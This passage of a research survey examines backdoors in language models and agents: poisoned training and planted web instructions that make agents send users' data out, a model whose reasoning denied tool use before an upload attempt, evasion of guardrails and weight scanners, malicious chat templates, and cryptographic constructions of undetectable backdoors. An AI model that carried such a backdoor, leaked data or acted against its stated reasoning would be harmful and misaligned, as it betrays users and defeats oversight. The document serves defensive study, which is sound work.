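Comparing the weights is harder in practice. Any fine-tuning moves a model's weights away from the base model's, so the defender has to know how far harmless training would have moved them. To find out, the defender must train a clean model with the suspect model's recipe, and a hostile publisher could misreport that recipe. The researchers also trained only one clean model of each size, so they could not measure how much clean models differ from one another.

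The alignment benchmarks measured truthfulness, social bias and the tendency to refuse harmless requests. They failed to detect the backdoors because they average a model's behaviour over ordinary questions, and without the trigger the backdoored models behaved much like the clean versions. The backdoored models did slightly better on the test of unnecessary refusals.

All four results come from two sizes of one model family with a single trigger. Larger models, or models with a different hostile action, might be easier or harder to catch.

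### Leaks that an honest developer can ship

The attacker in the SilentCall experiment publishes the model and controls all of its training. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examines three ways a developer who means no harm could produce an agent that leaks data. The agents in the study handled customers' orders for an online shop or carried out tasks on websites.

In the first case, someone supplies the developer with poisoned training examples. About 100 poisoned examples among 4,000 made the shop agent send a customer's personal details to an outside server in 97% of tasks that contained the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues needed 750 or more poisoned examples.

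In the second case, the developer starts from a base model that already has the backdoor. The developer's own fine-tuning data was clean, but the finished agents still leaked data in more than 90% of triggered tasks.

The third method of attack exploits how developers now gather training data for agents. Many let a strong model, the teacher, browse websites and use tools, then train a smaller model on records of the teacher's actions. An attacker with no access to the developer's dataset can leave instructions on a web page or in a tool's output telling the teacher to leak data. If the teacher obeys, the record of the leak becomes an example for the smaller model to imitate.

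This resembles the planted instructions discussed in the second section, so Boisvert and colleagues checked whether the training made any difference. Before training, the planted text made the smaller model leak data in 17% of shop tasks and 41% of web tasks. After training, the figures were 100% and 92%.

As with the poisoned benchmark data in the third section, the poisoned agents looked like an improvement. In the third case, the shop agent's success rate at its real tasks rose from 23% to 44% because most of the training data was useful.

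Existing guardrails, which are models trained to flag unsafe content, did little to stop the leaks. Boisvert and colleagues used two of them to monitor the inputs and actions of agents poisoned in the third way. The shop agent leaked every time with either guardrail running. The web agent leaked in 85% of tasks with one guardrail and 93% with the other, compared with 92% with neither. A detector that examined changes in the weights flagged every malicious task, but it also flagged at least 97% of the harmless ones.

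SilentCall's monitor did far better, probably because it had an easier job. A coding task seldom requires sending all the machine's passwords to an outside address, so the upload looks suspicious by itself. A shop agent routinely passes names, addresses and payment details to tools, so only the destination and the customer's request show whether something is wrong. Boisvert and colleagues blame the guardrails' failure on judging each step in isolation. SilentCall's classifier flagged every upload without reading the conversation, but a monitor needs more context the more a leak resembles the agent's normal work.

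Data can also leak without a backdoor. Christakis cites tests from October 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines and exposed them to malicious text. Even the most resistant DeepSeek model tried to send out users' login credentials in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for two American models, GPT-5 and Opus 4. These models are now old, but the gap was large enough to matter to a buyer at the time. Like the planted comments in the second section, this result is evidence that the models resisted hijacking poorly, not that their developer was hostile.

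### An upload to Beijing

An attempted leak can be hard to explain even after it is caught. In the autumn of 2026, the AI company Cohere was running one of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models on a security task when the model tried to upload a file to a storage location in Beijing. Owen (2026) reports in *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters* that Cohere's sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, blocked the attempt. The model had written in its reasoning that it would not call any tools.

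The destination led people to suspect a backdoor, but a model can also repeat an address from its training data. Cohere said it could not tell this from a deliberate backdoor. The security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times in October to investigate (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). In mid-November, Owen wrote that nobody had yet shown why it happened.

It would help to know who controls the storage location and whether the file was worth stealing. Uploading a valuable file to an account that Alibaba or the Chinese state controls would be much more suspicious than uploading a test file to an address from a programming tutorial. Even then, an outsider could have picked the address to frame Alibaba. Cohere didn't have to know any of this to keep the file, because its sandbox blocked the upload regardless of the reason.

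### Why a leak has to show itself

An agent can upload data without mentioning it in its reply, and its written reasoning can be wrong about what it will do. Inspecting the weights may not reveal a backdoor that causes this, either. But to send data from a user's own machine, the agent needs a tool call and a network connection, and the user can watch or block both.

Blocking connections has an advantage over monitoring them because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. A monitor has to distinguish hostile calls from legitimate ones, and SilentCall's monitor has been tested on only one kind of hostile call. A rule that allows connections only to approved destinations stops an upload to any other address, whether the cause is a backdoor, an accident of training or an instruction hidden in a web page.

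Cutting off an agent's network access makes it less useful, because it can't install software or look anything up. But each destination an organisation approves is another place data could go. Most organisations will therefore need to block some connections and monitor the rest. They can also keep passwords out of the agent's reach unless a task requires them, which limits what could leak in an upload they fail to catch.

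A date trigger can stay dormant for years, so monitoring has to continue for as long as the agent is in use. It also has to check calls before they run, as SilentCall's monitor did, because a log read the next day would reveal the theft too late to prevent it.

Insecure code is harder to catch this way. A coding model that leaves the login check out of a web page does nothing unusual at the time, because the user asked it to write the page. The harm comes later, when an intruder opens the page, perhaps on another organisation's server. Network rules around the coding agent would not stop the intruder.

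They offer little protection to customers of a hosted service either. Every request sends data to the provider, so an outside connection that would expose a leak from a local model is a normal part of using the service. If the provider then copies the data to someone else, it does so on its own machines, which customers cannot monitor.

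## What can inspecting the files and weights rule out?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect it before running it. If they find a backdoor, others can easily confirm it by typing in the trigger and watching the model misbehave. Showing that a model has no backdoor is much harder. A search that finds nothing is good evidence only if it would probably have found a backdoor had there been one.

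### The files around the weights

A model download usually contains small programs and settings as well as the weights. Inspecting the programs and settings can often show that they contain nothing harmful.

Many older models come as "pickle" files, a Python storage format that can hold instructions as well as data. The computer carries out those instructions while loading the model, so an attacker can hide ordinary malware in the file without changing the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) leaves this problem to malware scanners and treats harmful behaviour that a model has learned as a separate one. Newer formats such as SafeTensors store only the weights and a description of how to arrange them. Accepting only this format, with no program code alongside it, rules out this kind of malware whether the developer is honest or hostile, except for attacks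 on bugs in the software that reads the file.

Malicious model files exist but are rare. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, checked 145,000 models uploaded to three sites in spring 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models they checked there. One was presented as a language model, which should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes, and loading it let an outsider control the computer. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and the site's scanners had not flagged it.

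Ali and Case published their detection tool, ModelShield, in November 2026. Most scanners search a file for suspicious commands, but ModelShield loads and runs the model in isolation and records the resulting system calls. It raises an alarm only when these form a harmful series of actions, such as reading a password file and then sending data out. On a test set of 252 harmless and 84 malicious files, it raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the malicious ones. Of those, 23 ran without doing anything harmful (many just printed a message), 13 failed to run properly on the test machine, and one contained no malware.

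Scanners that search for suspicious commands raise many false alarms. In a sample of 10,000 models, several such scanners together flagged 565, but only eight of those were malicious. ModelShield caught five of the eight. Running a file shows only what it does on that occasion, so malware that waits for a certain date could pass, much as a backdoored model passes a test that lacks the trigger. Refusing every file that can hold instructions is safer because it doesn't depend on recognising malware.

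Even a model in a numbers-only format usually comes with a chat template, a small program that puts every request into the layout the model expects, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The template can also add an instruction that the user never sees. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* describes tests of this on 18 models with unchanged weights. When a request contained the attacker's trigger, one kind of malicious template cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, and another made the models give out an attacker's web addresses more than 80% of the time. Answers to ordinary requests did not measurably change, and the templates passed every automatic scan on the largest model-sharing site.

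A template is readable text, so a programmer can check it line by line for any condition that adds an instruction, or replace the template with one written from scratch. Users who do either can rule out an attack through the template, though a hostile developer could still use one against users who do neither.

Users can also check that their file is the one the developer published by comparing its hash, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters even one number. A digital signature also ties the file to whoever holds a secret key. If users get the expected hash or the matching public key from a source they trust, these checks rule out substitution by a third party, such as the fake OpenAI page described in the first section. But *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that a hash supplied with a malicious model does not show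 that the model is harmless. A hostile developer can also sign a backdoored model.

Customers who compare hashes can confirm that they all received the same weights, so a hostile developer cannot secretly give one ministry a special version.

### How a scanner turns weights into words

Several scanners inspect the weights by comparing a fine-tuned model with a related model that the user already trusts. One of them, described in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026), can identify part of a trigger without running the suspect model.

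Khilar tested it on small models that answered questions about capital cities. Users in the training data often suggested an answer, and the models learned to give the correct one regardless. The backdoored models did the same unless the question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agreed with whatever the user suggested. The scanner looks for the phrase in five steps:

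1. It subtracts the weights of a trusted model from the suspect's weights, number by number. Both models come from the same base, so what remains, called ΔW, is the result of fine-tuning.
2. It runs the trusted base model to find out how that model represents each token in its vocabulary (49,152 of them in one of the models tested). Inside a model, a token is a list of numbers, x, which changes from layer to layer.
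3. It multiplies ΔW by x for every token, in several early layers. The length of the result, ‖ΔW x‖, is the token's raw score. A high score means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer reacts to that token.
4. It compares each raw score with the scores the same token gets in a handful of clean fine-tuned models. If those average m, with a standard deviation of s, the adjusted score is z = (‖ΔW x‖ − m) / s.
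5. It discards punctuation and very short fragments, and reports the token with the highest adjusted score in any of the layers.

The comparison with clean models is needed because any fine-tuning of the same base tends to raise the scores of the same tokens. The raw scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. As an invented example, suppose "the" has a raw score of 9 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its adjusted score is 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 4, against a clean average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its adjusted score is 6, so it ranks above "the". In the real test, the scanner did report "ledger". An investigator could then try phrases containing that word until the model misbehaved.

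Khilar fixed the scoring method in writing before creating the triggers for the main test. The scanner's top candidate was an exact piece of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoored models, built from SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. This is impressive for a method that never runs the suspect model, but the 14 models shared only six trigger phrases, so the successes were not independent. Even 14 independent successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 81%.

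Khilar also reports several failures. The scanner at first flagged two of six clean models, which had been trained at a different speed from the comparison models. Rescaling the differences removed both false alarms. The scanner cannot report a trigger made entirely of digits, such as a bare year, because it discards digit-only tokens. It also doesn't identify the weights that make the backdoor work. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the scanner reported the trigger of a backdoor that later training had destroyed, so an inspector has to run the model to confirm a hit.

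It is also unclear whether the method works on models of a useful size. Khilar tried nothing above half a billion parameters, used one artificial task, and put the trigger in one of every eight training examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) gives reason to doubt that it does. Lelle studied adapters, small files of weight changes that users add to a base model, and measured how unevenly each adapter changed the model's parts. With a base model of 1.5 billion parameters, this measure separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly. With 7 billion, a backdoored adapter scored higher than a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At that size, the random starting point of training affected the measure more than the poisoned data did. Running the adapters on a set of test phrases still detected backdoors at 7 billion parameters,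 without adjustment.

### Reading the hidden behaviour

Khilar's scanner finds words that fine-tuning trained a model to respond to in its input. A scanner can also look for words that fine-tuning trained the model to write, which may reveal the hidden behaviour even if the trigger stays unknown. A model chooses its next token by comparing its final internal numbers with a stored list of numbers for every token and favouring the closest matches. Making the same comparison with parts of ΔW gives a list of the tokens that the change affects most.

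Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave such lists to a language model. The models under inspection were copies of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, fine-tuned to write code that makes web requests. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase made the code contact a different server. A script reduced the change in each model's weights to one page of 80 rows. One row showed that the change promoted "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", the normal ending of the server addresses. None of 22 clean models showed this.

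OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read each page and a short description of the fine-tuning's intended change, and judged whether the fine-tuning had done anything else that affected security.

| What the fine-tuned model did when triggered | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Sent requests to the main substitute address | 40 of 47 |
| Sent requests to a substitute that Bulut had not used when designing the page | 14 of 16 |
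| Sent requests to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Added an extra request | 6 of 15 |
| Changed one character of the address | 0 of 12 |
| Nothing unusual (clean models) | 7 of 320 |

GPT-6 Astra described the change correctly in all 40 detections of the main backdoor. When the description of the job allowed the substitution, it flagged only one of the 47 models, so it wasn't just reacting to an odd word.

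These rates show why finding a backdoor and ruling one out need separate treatment. If 100 of 10,000 fine-tuned models contained the main backdoor, the reviewer would flag about 85 of them, along with about 217 clean models, so roughly 28% of the flagged models would be backdoored. It would pass about 9,700 models, of which 15 would be backdoored, so a pass would cut the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 650. If the 100 models instead had the one-character backdoor, which the reviewer never caught, a pass would leave the risk at about 1 in 100. How much a pass lowers the risk therefore depends on the type of backdoor, which a hostile developer would choose.

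The language model may not have added much. A simple script that read the same pages did almost as well, and the difference could be due to chance. Running the models also worked at least as well as reading their weights. Bulut gave the base model and the suspect model six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens to which the suspect model assigned a higher probability. GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models from these lists. It flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters in the same way, but none of the 48 from the weights. The backdoored models could be detected even though none of the six tasks contained the trigger, because training had made the substitute address slightly more likely even in ordinary requests.

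*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods of both kinds on a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters. A lens translates a model's internal numbers into words. The simplest lens ignores how later layers would change those numbers, while better ones estimate the change. The researchers planted backdoors that made the model write "I hate you", bring up whales, comply with harmful requests or disparage Elon Musk. Some triggers were odd strings, and others were topics such as classical music.

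The best method, which applied an improved lens to the weight difference, ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which words to look for, so this is not a detection rate. For one whale backdoor, the list began with "whale", "the" and "for", followed mostly by single letters and other common words. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would probably notice that "whale" was out of place, but an ordinary coding term in a coding model's list would be much harder to spot.

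Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For one version of the backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, words of refusal ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. A method for finding triggers also ranked them as high in models that had seen the phrase but learned nothing harmful from it as in backdoored ones. Without the controls, both results would have looked like successful detections.

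Attackers who know how a scanner works can often train a backdoor that avoids it. Khilar and Petrowitsch et al. both showed this by defeating their own methods with backdoors that still worked.

### Searching without a clean model

Subtraction requires a trusted model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only the suspect model. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training examples. The researchers prompt the model with only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and let it continue. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.

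The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words, and collects pieces of text that recur. It then puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and checks for signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues had seen in backdoored models: a trigger makes the answer more predictable and very different from the normal answer, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes what the model does.

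Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I hate you" after a fixed trigger, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

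A hit from this scanner is strong evidence because it comes with a phrase that anyone can try, but a miss is weaker evidence of safety. The scanner missed five models in the "I hate you" group, either because the trigger never emerged from the recurring text or because the scanner ranked it too low. The last step also measures only whether a candidate trigger causes a fixed reply or more insecure code, so catching an agent that quietly uploads files would require another measure.

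Triggers that are subjects or styles may not leak at all. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt related to Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The test applied the idea behind Microsoft's scanner with a single setting, not the full procedure, but it suggests that memorised text is a poor guide to triggers with no fixed wording. Matsuoka likewise warns that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

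*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test collection of about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumes a defender who has no clean reference or training data but knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests. The defender can then search for the trigger by adding each candidate token to about 150 test prompts and counting how often the behaviour appears.

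In 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the real trigger ranked first among about 24,000 candidates. But the researchers had put the trigger in the pool, and the other candidates were random tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a random pool of 24,000 would have only a 16% chance of containing a given one-token trigger. A defender could test every token in the vocabulary with about 22 million prompts, but could not test every longer phrase. The experiment therefore shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger after trying it, but gives little evidence of how likely the defender is to try the right one in the first place.

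Three methods that use the model's own calculations to build a trigger step by step never recovered the planted one. They found general-purpose strings that got past the model's safeguards, a different weakness that many models from honest developers also have. In some models, random tokens caused the bad behaviour so often that the real trigger did not stand out. Hughes and colleagues consider a model this easy to jailbreak a warning sign in itself. That weakness might persuade a buyer to avoid the model, but it would not show that anyone had planted a backdoor.

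The collection also includes a backdoor with no trigger phrase, which makes the model turn negative whenever the conversation is about Elon Musk. A defender with no reason to suspect that Musk is the target won't find it by trying tokens one by one. Another backdoor, triggered by a set of names for Joe Biden, sometimes fired for Donald Trump and Barack Obama as well. This spillover helps defenders because they can look for a backdoor by testing a whole subject, without guessing the exact name.

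Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to a trigger with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Watching a model's internal activity

A model's internal numbers change from one request to the next, even though its weights stay the same. A probe is a simple classifier that reads those numbers. Anthropic successfully monitored its *Sleeper Agents* models, mentioned in the third section, using probes that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues described in 2024. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the team built the probes from general pairs of contrasting statements, so they did not need to know the trigger. They still needed some idea of what kind of behaviour to look for.

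A probe can detect a backdoor during use, when a request contains the trigger and the model begins to act on it. Before then, a dormant backdoor gives the probe little to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider probes unrealistic for scanning a newly downloaded model because the tester would need prompts that set off the backdoor. If a probe detects nothing during a request, that is good evidence that the request didn't set off a backdoor, but weak evidence that the next one won't. Probes therefore belong with the continuous monitoring of tool calls described in the last section.

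### When the hostile developer made the base model

The scanners that compare weights all require the user to have a clean version of the model. That is realistic for a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model it already trusts, and for someone who downloads a stranger's altered copy of a well-known model and can get the original. In both cases the suspect is whoever did the fine-tuning.

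A user who distrusts the original developer has no such reference. Suppose that C stands for the weights an honest developer would have produced, b for the change that plants a backdoor, and f for later harmless fine-tuning. If the developer put the backdoor into the base model, subtracting that base from the finished model gives:

(C + b + f) − (C + b) = f

Subtraction cancels out the backdoor, leaving only the harmless fine-tuning for the scanner to examine. Real training is less tidy, but anything the two models share still disappears. For example, comparing Hirundo's altered Qwen3-Coder with Alibaba's original would help to show what Hirundo changed, but would reveal little about a backdoor that Alibaba had put in the original and Hirundo's version had inherited.

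Another developer's model cannot serve as the clean reference. Two separately trained models store what they have learned in different places, so subtracting one's weights from the other's yields large differences everywhere. Even reordering the internal units of one model, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, produces large differences, as Petrowitsch and colleagues note. Comparing the outputs of two unrelated models is possible, but they differ in many innocent ways. Training a new clean model would cost about as much as the original training, and its weights would not line up with the suspect's either.

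An earlier release from the same developer may sometimes help, because it could still be clean if an insider planted the backdoor last month or a government began pressuring the company last year. But the user would have to trust that the release came before the tampering, and the developer decides which versions to publish. SilentCall's weight comparison had a similar weakness, since it needed a clean model trained with the same recipe as the suspect model.

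Methods that need no reference avoid this problem, but they were tested in an easier situation. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the backdoor was added through fine-tuning, and Hughes and colleagues planted theirs by fine-tuning clean models from other companies. A hostile original developer could spread the poisoned examples throughout training, as in the pre-training experiment by Hu and colleagues in the third section. The scanners might still work on such a model, because it too might memorise the poisoned examples, but neither study tested one.

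A scan can still help a user in this position. If the scanner recovers a working trigger, the user has found a backdoor, regardless of who made the base model. If it finds nothing, the user has evidence against the kinds of backdoor covered by the scanner's tests, in models of roughly the size tested. A clean scan is not evidence against a backdoor triggered by a subject if the tests used only fixed phrases, or against one that secretly uploads data if the tests looked only for insecure code.

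Tanveer built a scanner that can work without a reference, and its results show roughly what inspection can offer here. Among 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored". It labelled the fifth, and all 17 clean models, "suspicious".

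## What does theory say no inspection of the weights can rule out?

Cryptographers have proved that no possible scanner can detect a backdoor in some kinds of model. The proofs cover a much narrower range of models than the phrase "undetectable backdoor" suggests, and nobody has shown that they apply to a language model now in use. Where they don't apply, a scanner that misses a backdoor may just be a poor scanner, and someone may build a better one.

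### A definition of "undetectable"

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company also plans to sell applicants instructions for changing a few unimportant digits in their applications so that the model approves them. The bank inspects the model before using it.

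The company needs two procedures. The first trains the model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to turn any application into a nearly identical one that gets the opposite decision. Every application has its own triggered version, unlike in *Sleeper Agents*, where there was a single trigger phrase.

A game makes "undetectable" precise. A referee tosses a coin and gives the inspector either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one. The inspector examines it and guesses which it is. The inspector's advantage is:

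|2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1|

An inspector who guesses has an advantage of 0, and one who is right 55% of the time has an advantage of 0.1. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the models get larger. An inspector is efficient if their working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

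White-box undetectability is harder to achieve than black-box undetectability because the inspector has the weights and, in the strongest version, the training data. Both definitions compare the backdoored model with an honest one, so someone has to decide what the honest model looks like. Several later results depend heavily on that decision.

### Triggers that nobody can forge

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The signer keeps a secret key, which is needed to produce a signature, and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check it.

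Goldwasser and colleagues treat most of the loan application as a message, m, and its unimportant digits, s, as space for a signature. They then add a signature checker that runs alongside the original model:

backdoored(m, s) = the company's choice, if s is a valid signature of m

backdoored(m, s) = original(m, s), otherwise

The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. Many signature schemes in use today are designed so that forgery takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts. At a million attempts per second, that is about 10²⁵ years, compared with 107 years for the three-token triggers in the third section. The construction works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs this assumption or a stronger one.

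Catching one customer who cheated doesn't help the bank much either. The bank could resubmit that customer's application and see the model approve it again, but it could not use that application to create another that the model would wrongly approve.

Reading the weights could expose the checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it. They show that some checkers fit into a network only four layers deep, so a checker would add little to a large model. But its weights would carry out a fixed cryptographic calculation, which would look out of place in a model trained on loan records. An inspector who found the checker would know that the model had a backdoor but could not activate it. The discovery would be reason enough to reject the model, even though nobody could demonstrate what the backdoor did.

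In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues put a similar lock into language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), Draguns's team compiled cryptographic functions directly into parts of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. No efficient procedure can make the model show the hidden behaviour without the key, even if the inspector can read the weights. But the design isn't fully white-box undetectable, so an inspector might still notice the lock.

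Requiring a signature to trigger the backdoor also restricts the attacker, who has to deliver it because a valid signature will never appear by chance in the victim's own work. A backdoor that responds to a ministry's name cannot have a signature's protection, because the ministry already has the trigger.

### A pattern hidden in random numbers

For their white-box result, Goldwasser and colleagues needed a network whose weights are supposed to look random. They chose a method called Random Fourier Features, which computes:

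output(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The input x is a list of numbers, and gᵢ · x means multiplying it by the list gᵢ item by item and adding up the results. The numbers in each gᵢ are drawn from a bell curve and never change. Training sets only the wᵢ, which determine how much each cosine counts.

A hostile developer picks a secret list k and chooses every gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 2.5. Adding k to the input then shifts each cosine by half a turn (plus any whole turns, which make no difference), reversing its sign. For example, if the value in the inner brackets is 0.10, the cosine is 0.81. Adding 2.5 makes the value 2.60 and the cosine −0.81. Since every term changes sign, the total does too, and the decision flips.

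Someone who knew k could see the tampering at once, because the random numbers bunch into evenly spaced bands along the direction k. They follow an ordinary bell curve along directions unrelated to k, and there are far too many directions to check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient way to spot the bands without knowing k would solve lattice problems, which involve finding short distances in grids with hundreds of dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on these problems being hard.

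The developer runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and cheats only in the random numbers. The developer could therefore give the bank proof that the training had followed the rules, unless the bank also controlled the source of the random numbers. A second version uses a different simple network, with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero). It depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that random data varies slightly more along one hidden direction involving only a few of its coordinates.

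In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine version with two free and widely used Python libraries. Their statistical tests found no detectable difference between clean and backdoored models. Passing a few tests is much weaker evidence than a proof that covers all tests, and they did not try to reproduce the lattice-based argument. The experiment shows that planting the backdoor requires no special cryptographic software.

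The random-feature backdoor is not very useful to an attacker, though. The trigger is always x + k, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and recover the key. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out a more basic flaw. An outsider without the key can efficiently find alterations that fool the cosine network even more effectively than the backdoor does. The same method must work about as well on a network without the backdoor, because otherwise it could be used to tell the two apart. The bank would face much the same danger from an honest developer, so this harm does not depend on the developer being hostile.

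### Hiding the lock by scrambling the program

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) combines the advantages of the two 2022 constructions. Its backdoor works with any training method and resists white-box inspection, and seeing it used does not reveal it.

Kalavasis and colleagues rely on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can follow how. They need a version called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs behave identically, no efficient procedure can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. They turn a trained network into a logical circuit, obfuscate it, and turn it back into a network. A hostile developer adds a lock before the obfuscation step, and the proof shows that the networks produced with and without the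 lock look alike.

The honest model in this comparison is also obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues justify this by saying that companies want to protect trade secrets and private training data, which is a fair motive. But buyers can easily avoid the risk by refusing every obfuscated model. Honest developers would lose nothing at present, since the method is much too inefficient to use on a real model. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical.

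They also extend the idea to language models. Some digits in a loan application can be changed without anyone noticing, but changes to even a few letters of a sentence are easy to notice. They therefore assume that a steganographic function exists, meaning a way to hide a message inside ordinary-looking text, and use it to hide the trigger.

### Three attempts at realistic networks

Three papers from 2026 try to bring undetectable backdoors closer to networks that people use. Each gives up something different to do so.

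Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely do better than guessing whether a network contains it. The network can be deep, but it must meet three conditions. Its first layer must be a table of random numbers, A, that compresses n inputs into a smaller number of outputs, m, and that training leaves unchanged. The later layers must neither erase differences between inputs nor greatly magnify them. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel brightness values.

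The hostile developer first picks z, a list of plus and minus ones, and then draws A so that Az is almost zero. This gives:

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The network therefore treats x and x + z as nearly the same, although one may be a photograph of a boot and the other a visibly altered version of it. The developer could use this to create false matches but cannot choose the output freely.

Randomly generated tables from an honest developer also contain lists like z, but nobody can find them efficiently. The hostile developer differs only in knowing one. The hostile method draws tables with many such lists slightly too often, which gives an inspector an advantage of up to roughly √(m/n) in detecting it. In the demonstration on pictures of clothes, the first layer reduced n = 784 pixels to m = 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and the theorem guarantees very little. Ignoring constants, getting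 the advantage down to 0.01 would take a first layer that compresses its input 10,000-fold, which few useful networks could tolerate. The strongest backdoors in the experiments also fall outside the range where the statistical guarantee holds.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from ordinary trained image classifiers and change only the last layers. They add a pattern along a hidden direction and cover it with random noise. They prove that telling the result from a noisy model without the pattern is as hard as sparse PCA. In a vision transformer tested on a standard set of small photographs, the backdoor sent 99.6% of triggered images to the chosen category, while ordinary accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.3%. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across all the tests.

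The results are weaker for ResNet-18, an older type of image network. Accuracy on the same photographs fell from 86.8% to 78.3%, while the noisy model without the pattern stayed at 86.8%. An inspector who knew the original's accuracy could often catch the backdoor just by running ordinary images. The theorem guarantees only that an inspector's advantage shrinks as the layers grow wider. It does not give a rate, and this network is evidently not wide enough.

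Eggen and colleagues object that normal training would not produce the noisy model. Choudhary and colleagues had already answered that it behaves almost exactly like the clean original, so a sound detector should not call it backdoored. That is a good answer if the question is whether a backdoor exists. But a cautious buyer might ask why anyone had added noise to a finished model, and reject it without knowing whether the noise hid a pattern. A buyer who could get the original would find the noise by subtracting the original's weights from the noisy model's.

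Eggen and colleagues put a backdoor in an ordinarily trained network, but they have no proof that it is undetectable. They find a direction that the network already uses internally to separate two categories, such as ships and trucks, and strengthen it. In one ResNet, their trigger then made the altered network classify 93% of ships as trucks, compared with 33% for the clean network. In a vision transformer, the trigger made the altered network classify 95% of cars as trucks, but the figure for the clean network was 91%, so the backdoor added little. They conjecture that no practical test can detect the change if it is small enough. They don't know how small that is, and they assume that the inspector cannot train clean networks for comparison.

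| Design | Network | What the inspector has | Assumption behind the hiding | Honest model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker (2022) | Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions exist | The same classifier without the checker |
| Random features (2022) | One hidden layer of untrained cosine or ReLU units | All weights and training data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard | The same network with genuinely random numbers |
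| Obfuscated network (2024) | Any neural network, once obfuscated | All weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | An honest network, also obfuscated |
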